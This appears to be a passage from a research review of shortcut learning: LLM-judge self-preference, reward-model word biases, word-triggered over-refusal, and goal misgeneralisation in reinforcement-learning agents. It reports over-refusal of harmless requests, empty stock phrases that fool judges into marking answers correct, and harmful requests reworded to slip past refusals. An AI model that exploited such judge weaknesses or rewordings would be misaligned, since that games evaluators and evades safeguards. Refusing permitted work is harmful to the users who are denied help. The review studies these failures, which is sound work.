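AI judges often rate their own answers higher than those of other models, possibly because their own answers are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports the raw rating differences for ten recent judges. Kimi K2.6 rated its own answers 1.09 points higher than other models' answers, GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experimenters controlled for other differences.

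*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for question difficulty by comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Both rates will be high on questions too hard for the judge, so only the difference between them counts as self-preference.

Another method is to have several judges assess the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with answers to medical questions and found self-preference in every judge, most of all in two GPT models, Terra and Sol. The result depended heavily on the measure. Terra had the most negative score bias of any judge towards its own answers, at −0.75 on a five-point scale, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. This can happen when a judge gives all answers low scores but still scores its own higher than the rest. Ranks are not affected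 by this strictness, so the main analysis compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the ranks other judges gave it.

If judges do favour their own writing, the cue may be predictability rather than authorship. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favour text with low *perplexity*, meaning text the judge finds easy to predict. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, but so is similar writing by others. This would fit the finding, cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), that judges also favour models that behave like them. If predictability is the cue, replacing a judge with a close relative of the model under test would not remove the bias.

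### Credit for empty phrases

Some AI judges mark a response as correct when it contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run failed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of stock openings that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them as correct, although it had a reference answer to compare them with.

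The experimenters then gave ten such responses, including single punctuation marks, to several judges. On a set of questions on many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, and GPT-4o 10%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted less than 1%. On a second set of questions, o1 accepted one of the phrases 11% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

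Such phrases do come before correct solutions in ordinary text, so they resemble the other cues. But the responses here have no quality for the judge to weigh against the cue, so accepting them is clearly an error. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones such as Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted only 9% of the empty responses on the first set. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, possibly because a capable judge otherwise starts to solve the question itself and then credits the response with its own solution.

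## Value attached to single words

Reward models attach value to single words as well as to features of whole answers, such as length, lists and flattery. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured this with a method they call *exhaustive token search*. They tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard.

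Researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. The tokens include words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of computer code.

The same developer built two of the reward models from different language models (their *base models*), one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE". Its highest-ranked words also included "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model gave its highest score to "freedom". The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's went mostly to code fragments.

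Christian and colleagues suggest that the bottom of the first list reflects training for harmlessness and the bottom of the second reflects training for helpfulness. But a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the two models learned from the same preference data. The difference therefore more likely comes from the base models.

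The first study also had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. On average, two models ordered a pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, and a model agreed with the visitors about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, "Sports bra" in one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another. The 65% is a poor measure of accuracy because the visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures. But the disagreement between the models doesn't depend on the visitors, and it means engineers can't assume one highly ranked reward model will do the same job as another.

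Adding text to a single word can change its score a lot. The small Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56. In a search for high-scoring answers of two or three tokens, the same word between double asterisks, the Markdown code for bold type, scored 9.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large would mean that people prefer the version with asterisks 99% of the time.

### Frequent words and the reversed question

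Common English words tended to score higher. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis while controlling for each word's sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models gave common words significantly higher scores.

| Question asks for | Without controlling for sentiment | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
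| the best thing | 10 | 2 |
| the worst thing | 7 | 8 |

They compare this to the "mere-exposure effect", people's tendency to like things they have often encountered, and suggest that word frequencies from pretraining carry over into the reward. The evidence is strongest for "worst". For "best", most of the apparent effect disappeared after controlling for sentiment. It is also unclear how much of the remaining effect is a mistake, since a common word is often a more sensible answer than an obscure one.

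Reversing the question showed that a word's value mostly changes with the prompt. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the models were not just rewarding cheerful vocabulary. But the ranking did not completely reverse. "Sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions, and code fragments scored badly on both.

The models also made finer distinctions among good answers than among bad ones. For the "greatest" question, the score changed more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative words in eight of the ten models. For "worst", where negative words are the better answers, five models showed the opposite pattern. Christian and colleagues suspect this happens because annotators have to pick the better answer, not the worse one. But with only two answers, picking the better one also identifies the worse one,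 so the wording of the instruction could matter only if it changed which answer people picked, and the study did not test that.

### Words for groups of people

Some names of identity groups scored very low. In the small Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. A search for the short answers that scored lowest in the small Gemma-based model found strings containing "Jews", both when the question was about the greatest thing and when it was about the worst. Visitors to the ranking website put "Black people" at about 200th place, while its average rank among the models was 6,591. The gap was similar for sexual terms, and "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among people and 5,913th among the models.

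A reward model should give a low score to any group's name as an answer to what the worst thing ever is, because that answer is hateful. The concern is that the model also gives low scores to group names as the greatest thing ever, so it seems to penalise the names themselves. Christian and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained with such a model could learn to avoid mentioning these groups, which they call "linguistic erasure".

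They attribute this to reward models being trained partly for harmlessness, on data in which group names appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. If so, the names are less common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, which is the mean spurious bias described in the section on preference data, with a negative sign. The reward model would then give the names a negative weight, even though the annotators objected only to the hatred. Hate-speech detectors have made a similar mistake before, flagging harmless comments because they contained words such as "Muslim".

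The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. To do so, researchers would have to count how often each name appears in preferred and rejected answers, then retrain the model on data in which each name appears equally often in both. Christian and colleagues note that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to its source. The examples are also among the most striking from very long lists. To show that naming a minority lowers the score, researchers would have to compare many groups, including majorities, in answers that are otherwise identical.

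### Leanings that come from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" might have been specific to two models and one question. In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested it on ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "friendship" and "love".

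For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for negative questions. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If two bell curves were that far apart, a random draw from the higher one would exceed a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

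These leanings are relative. On average, communion words took 5 of the top ten places in the Gemma-based models and agency words took none. Even in the Llama-based models, communion words outnumbered agency words, 3.7 to 2.3.

The same leanings appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words, both before and after the developers trained them to follow instructions. To compare two language models across the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues started from the implicit reward used in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for an answer. Its weakness here is that it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*:

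½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability p of 0.1 and Llama gives it a probability q of 0.4, the plain log-ratio is 1.39 and the weighted one is 0.35. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a hundred million has a plain log-ratio of 9.2, which would rank it far above "Freedom", but its weighted log-ratio is practically zero.

To check the weighted measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words for authority, such as "obedience", and compared it with the original model. The measure identified the ten words more reliably than most of the alternatives they tried.

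They then compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" leaned more towards Llama than "Love" did, and "Love" was always among the two tokens that leaned most towards Gemma. This is strong evidence about these two families, but it concerns only one question, and the 21 results aren't independent because each model appears in several pairings.

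The gap also tended to grow with model size. The score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 when a small Llama model was compared with the smallest Gemma to 1.29 when the same Llama was compared with the largest. Llama's probabilities were the same each time, so the larger Gemma must have given "Freedom" a lower probability. That could reflect a stronger leaning, but larger models may also concentrate more of their probability on their most likely answer.

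In the comparison of the smallest Gemma with that Llama model, the double asterisk, which marks bold text, leaned more towards Gemma than any other token, including "Love". The high score for "LOVE" in bold came from a reward model built on the same small Gemma, so the reward model may have inherited some of its preference for formatting too.

### How much preference data it takes

To see whether training removes the leanings, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with the same data and settings for both. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More pairs narrowed the gap, and they estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate it.

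There were two exceptions. The first was a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma-based one. Its leaning did not fade during training, and it still differed clearly from the Llama-based model after 106,000 pairs. The second was a pair of existing Llama- and Gemma-based models that still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Because these models differed from the others in both method and data, comparing them doesn't show how much the extra pairs helped.

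The experimenters tracked the gap with a single question. They also used LoRA, so training all the weights might remove more of the leaning.

### Is an inherited leaning a shortcut?

An inherited leaning is a value association, but it doesn't fit the definition of a shortcut. Two models trained on identical pairs still ranked the words differently, so no cue in those pairs can explain the difference.

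Both problems do stem from underspecification. Preference training changes a model only where the pairs produce an error signal. If hardly any pairs compare an answer about freedom with one about friendship, the model can fit the data while keeping most of its initial leaning. In the earlier worked examples, the weights started at zero, so the models had no initial leaning to keep.

If a cue has weight at the optimum, it will keep that weight however many similar preference pairs engineers add. An inherited leaning, however, should fade as they add more pairs relevant to it, as it did with Llama and Gemma. The Qwen result fits this account less well, unless the preference data supported Qwen's leaning or contained too little evidence against it.

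A leaning toward "freedom" or "love" can be a fault even though neither is a wrong answer, because a reward model is supposed to represent the people who labelled its data. If two models trained on the same labels disagree, at most one of them can represent those people accurately.

The leaning would be a more serious problem if it affected choices where it was irrelevant, for example by making a model prefer an answer that mentions friendship over a more accurate one. The experiments used one-word answers, so they can't show whether this happens. Christian and colleagues claim that the bias affects chatbots trained against these models, but their evidence is the list of top-scoring words rather than the behaviour of such chatbots.

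### Refusing a request because of one word

The evidence that training ties a value to a word is more direct for harm judgements. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which a chatbot may refuse because of the word "kill", like the request about a frozen program in the first section.

Such refusals were fairly rare in the leading chatbots of 2024, which newer models have since replaced. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) measured how often these chatbots fully answered the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that look unsafe. Claude 3.5 answered 88%, GPT-4o 92%, o1 93% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 94%.

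Over-refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on how the experimenters detect a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that a safety classifier usually reported less over-refusal than a search for typical refusal phrases. The classifier checks for harmful content, so it can miss a polite refusal of a harmless request, which contains none.

A more informative test is to replace the suspect word and leave the rest of the request unchanged. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes a harmless request about a cake that Llama 3.1 8B refused until the experimenters replaced words such as "dangerous" and "explode". Zhang and colleagues ran this test systematically on eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. In harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse, they replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage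 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

They also ranked 71,583 words by how strongly each one, when added to a harmless prompt, pushed the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked highest. The ranking predicted behaviour on new prompts well. Adding words near the top raised the refusal rate, and adding words from the bottom 1% lowered it by 16.5 percentage points.

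However, a word's effect depends on the prompt around it. When the experimenters repeated the ranking with different harmless prompts, the new ranking correlated with the first at only 0.32, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. The models also differed from each other, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. A fixed list of trigger words would therefore describe any one model poorly.

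Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training creates this sensitivity. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, come closer to testing this, because they built the association into the training data themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five words, with responses that explained what was wrong with the request. In each version of the data, they added a stock refusal, such as an apology, only when the request contained one chosen word. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. The middle column of the table averages results from the four models whose stock refusals were paired with a different word.

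| Word in the harmless question | Answered, no stock refusals | Answered, refusals tied to another word | Answered, refusals tied to this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the word. For "money", most of the fall from 60% occurred whichever word the refusals were tied to. The smallest differences are only about three questions out of 50, but all five differences are in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times.

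The stock refusal seems to make the problem worse. When every training response to a harmful request began with one, the model answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 71% when the responses contained only the reasons. Replacing the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" raised the rate only to 44%. Any fixed opening apparently lets the model learn a simple link between how a request looks and the first few words of the response. Without one, the model has to produce reasons that fit the request.

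Some over-refusal is unrelated to alarming words. One model that Xue and colleagues trained refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, so if it refused requests containing "kill", that would be weak evidence that the word was the cause.

### Harmful requests without the usual words

A model that judges harm by vocabulary can also accept a harmful request worded in ordinary language. Common safety tests are likely to miss this. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain far more overtly alarming words and phrases than real attackers would be likely to use. On such data, a model that recognises only the words can do about as well as one that recognises the harm, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model recognises harm.

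XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so it can be used to measure both how often a model refuses safe requests and how often it fails to refuse unsafe ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained a model to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests, then measured both errors. The model refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and failed to refuse 24% of the unsafe ones, so testing only for over-refusal would have made it look well calibrated.

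Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by comparing harmful requests with versions that kept the meaning but lacked the most alarming word. All eight models refused the reworded versions less often, by 8 to 23 percentage points. The measured harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04, so many of the responses that no longer counted as refusals may have given little harmful help. Language models, rather than human annotators, checked that the rewording had preserved the meaning.

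For about a quarter of the harmful requests, the experimenters' method produced no substitute word that kept the meaning without sounding harmful. In those requests, the original word names the harm itself, so a model that reacts to it is using at least part of the intended feature.

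## Agents that pursue a cue instead of the reward

A reinforcement-learning agent makes many decisions in a row, so a misplaced value can lead it through a whole series of actions toward the wrong goal, whereas a chatbot that refuses a request because of one word makes a single bad decision. Researchers call the agent's failure *goal misgeneralisation*. In new conditions, the agent keeps its skills but pursues a *proxy goal*, something that coincided with the rewarded goal in training. An agent that gets stuck in new conditions has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

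### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

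The training levels varied enough to teach the agent to handle new obstacles, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

A maze experiment gave a similar result. The agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the experimenters varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

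The proxy can also be a means to the reward. In the keys-and-chests maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it picked up. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

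### What the critic valued

The critic is the most direct measure of a misplaced value in these experiments because it gives every situation a numerical estimate of future reward. The first section's finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic comes from averaging these estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, even when no coin was there.

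The experimenters then let the agent walk through the end wall, past the coin's usual position. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. If the actor, which chooses the moves, had sought the positions the critic rated highest, it would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it walked through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Apparently the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

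The two parts share most of their network but have separate output layers. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, without testing a more specific cause. One plausible cause is that the critic, unlike the part that chooses actions, is trained to predict future reward, which is discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. At 100 steps from the coin, discounting lowers the predicted value only from 10 to about 9, but the risk of dying on the way lowers it further. An accurate prediction therefore depends on how much of the level remains, and the end wall is a good indicator of that.

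The actor learns to repeat moves that led to more reward than the critic had estimated. In these levels, nearly all the useful moves lead right, so the actor can do well without recognising the wall. Neither the actor nor the critic was trained on what lies beyond the wall. After training, the actor chooses its moves without using the critic's estimates, so those estimates can't steer it back to the place the critic values most.

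An engineer who inferred the agent's intentions from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay at the wall. Even if the critic's values were correct, the actor might not pursue them.

### Checking whether the agent seeks the coin

An agent's rate of collecting the coin is weak evidence of whether it seeks the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

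The paper promotes Aligned AI's proprietary remedy, which raised the figure to 71.70%, so its writers had an interest in showing that ordinary training fails. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than that baseline implied, even when training never placed the coin randomly, so it may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

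Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They wanted the agent to hand over to an expert in unfamiliar situations. To find out how well this could work, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide, at each step, whether the expert should take over. One controller received the screen image, and the other only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer.

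| Controller's input | Called the expert, coin present | Called the expert, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's internal activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second controller called for help near ledges, where the coin often lay, whether or not a coin was there. The controller could have used the coin's position if the activations had encoded it.

This evidence is indirect. The second controller did very well with its ledge rule, so it had little need to look for the coin. An earlier layer of the agent might also still represent the coin. But if the result holds, the CoinRun agent is like the one-pixel network, which may never have built the intended feature. Retraining only the agent's output layers would then not make it seek the coin.

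### Colour, shape and random seeds

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). This would be a failure if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but training gave it no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

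Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the line and the gem were not equally visible to the agent. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. They corrected this in a simpler maze and trained over 1,000 agents. In one test, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

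A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on the green channel will also respond to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. To test this explanation, the experimenters trained new agents on plain black backgrounds. Across these agents, the strength of preference for a green line over a red one explained 56% of the variation in preference for the gem over the red line. Reliance on the green channel therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent colour preference.

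Some random seeds produced very unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Testing only a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed it.

In other mazes, shape mattered more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, 96 of them in two stages with a goal for each stage. They then offered the agents pairs of objects. Agents kept some of the value they had learned for the first goal's features, even when the second goal lacked them. If the goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the second goal's other feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

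Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a weight. An object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on an object raises those weights until the object's value reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, all features are equally easy to learn, and an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of black cross |
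|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the second stage starts, the cross already supplies half of the target, so black gains only 0.5. The agent should then prefer a red ring to a black ring, even though its most recent training rewarded black. The effect resembles gradient starvation.

The full model, which also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, predicted the agents' choices well. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a fairly small effect overall. Brown and Young used one seed per training sequence, which makes the results for individual agents less reliable.

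### How many levels must separate the cue from the goal

The 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many training levels must be *distinguishing* (levels where pursuing the proxy loses reward) for an agent to learn the intended goal. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner succeeds in 99% of them. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it can improve that agent's score by at most one percentage point.

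An agent that fully pursues a proxy can still count as well trained if the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the reward is no larger than the amount by which training may fall short of the best average reward. This theorem establishes only that the failure is possible.

*Minimax-regret training* gives the rare levels more weight. Regret is the best achievable reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary selects mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the adversary looked for low reward instead, it could waste training on impossible levels, which have zero regret because no agent could do better.

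In theory, if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward on any later mixture of the same levels is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee holds only if the reward is correct on the levels that distinguish the cue from the reward and the adversary can find those levels.

The experimenters tested both kinds of training in three small maze environments. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones when the cheese was usually in the corner, about 1% when it was usually on a dish, and about 10% with keys and chests. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with even less.

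The best method could alter levels as well as select them, and it had access to the exact best possible score for each one. It was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level. When its alterations could create distinguishing levels, it could succeed even if the original training set had none.

Engineers seldom know the exact best score for a level, so the practical version uses the highest score the agent has reached on it. With keys and chests, this did worse than ordinary training. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so the estimated best score is too low and the levels that would correct the agent appear to have little regret.

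### When the reward itself is learned

The experiments described so far used a correct reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied simulated robots whose reward was learned from preferences. For each task, they generated 52,326 preference pairs of robot movements, using the true reward to decide which movement was better. They trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained a policy to maximize the learned reward.

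| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Policy's success with true reward | Policy's success with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The reward models gave the poor policies higher scores than the good ones (45.0 against 3.4 in the reaching task, for example). The poor policies had therefore maximised the learned reward, and the reward models were at fault. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* and relates it to the CoinRun failure.

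Suppose the feeding robot's spoon is at position +20 when it is 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −20 behind the head. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, so a lower number almost always meant a better position. The reward model learned to favour lower numbers instead of shorter distances to the mouth, and the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

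In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Performance improved drastically when the experimenters removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

Leaving out a relevant input also hurt performance. When the feeding reward model had no information about the food, the resulting policy succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the model had that information. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information. The reward model had given too much weight to the inputs it did have, much as a model with no measure of completeness may rely on length instead.

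### Goal or cue-driven behaviour?

The word "goal" suggests that an agent has a target and will look for a way to reach it. Langosco and colleagues make this testable by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of an agent's positions and moves. On the *agent* explanation, the system acts to maximise some reward R. On the *device* explanation, it follows some fixed rule d that turns what it observes into moves. Each explanation averages over many possible rewards or rules, weighted by their prior probabilities η:

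p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules d

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average.

Suppose a system on a grid of 400 squares takes 20 steps, each bringing it closer to one corner. If two of the four moves are equally good at every step, a system heading for that corner would take this exact path with probability (1/2)²⁰. A system that moves at random would take it with probability (1/4)²⁰, which is about a million times smaller. The observer didn't know in advance which of the 400 squares was the target, so we divide the first probability by 400. The path is still about 2,600 times more probable if the system is pursuing a target than if it is moving at random.

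Langosco and colleagues computed the probabilities for four types of path on a grid of this size. The agent explanation received a probability of at least 99.99% for paths that went to the old target after it had moved, and 6.7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. But the researchers had constructed these paths to imitate the two failures. They did not compute the probabilities for their CoinRun agent, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

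The result also depends on which devices the observer allows. The devices in this test could detect only the type of square directly ahead, so they could not head for a distant corner from any starting point. A rule such as "move right and jump when something is in the way" needs little more information than those devices had, so with slightly more capable devices, the CoinRun agent might not count as goal-directed.

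The DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* uses a looser definition that requires no internal representation of a goal. A system meets it if it is capable of the intended task in the new setting but behaves in a way that fits a different task. In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following the partner and collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck, so that failure did not count as goal misgeneralisation.

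Brown and Young found evidence that such behaviour is at least consistent. They used the Bradley-Terry model to score each object from an agent's choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. But an agent with a fixed attraction to each colour and shape would also behave consistently, so this result supports stable value associations but doesn't show that the agents represent a goal.

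The distinction between pursuing a goal and following a cue matters when it changes what we predict an agent will do. The mouse has to take different routes to reach the same corner in unfamiliar mazes, so calling the corner its goal helps predict what it will do in the next maze. "Cue-driven behaviour" is enough to describe the CoinRun actor because it has no destination that would make it stop or turn back, as the permeable wall showed.

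Language models can show a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test that gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions. Each expression had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "ask at least one question", and the model followed the second rule.

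The evidence about newer language-model agents is less direct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on feedback may reward agents for appearing correct instead of completing tasks, and that a small error in the learned objective can affect many later actions. Both concerns are plausible, but the review does not test them.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language-model agent navigating a grid. The agent's activations contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence that an agent represents a goal than the CoinRun agent provides. However, the experiments varied the grid's size, its obstacles and the structure of the goals, so they test whether the agent represents a goal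 more than whether training could have given it the wrong one.

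## Finding shortcuts inside a model

A behavioural test can find a cue only if someone, or a program such as UNMASK, varies it. Researchers who can read a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input, can look for patterns without first guessing the cue. They can also alter a pattern to see whether the score changes.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map shows how much each part of an input contributed to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network estimates a child's age from hand X-rays, and the map highlights a hospital's tag instead of the bones, the network is probably using the tag.

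In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether such maps help someone who doesn't already suspect the tag. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of each set. They then added the cue to pictures that a network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as spurious if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

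The experimenters compared maps on a similarity scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to zero. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The normal network didn't use the tag, but its maps still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a network relied on it when it didn't. No method reliably detected reliance on the blurred background.

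An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at pictures without one, where no map can highlight it. On such pictures, the similarity between the spurious and normal networks' maps ranged from 0.35 to 0.75. The maps did differ at the lower values, but an engineer seldom has a normal network for comparison, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag was the cause.

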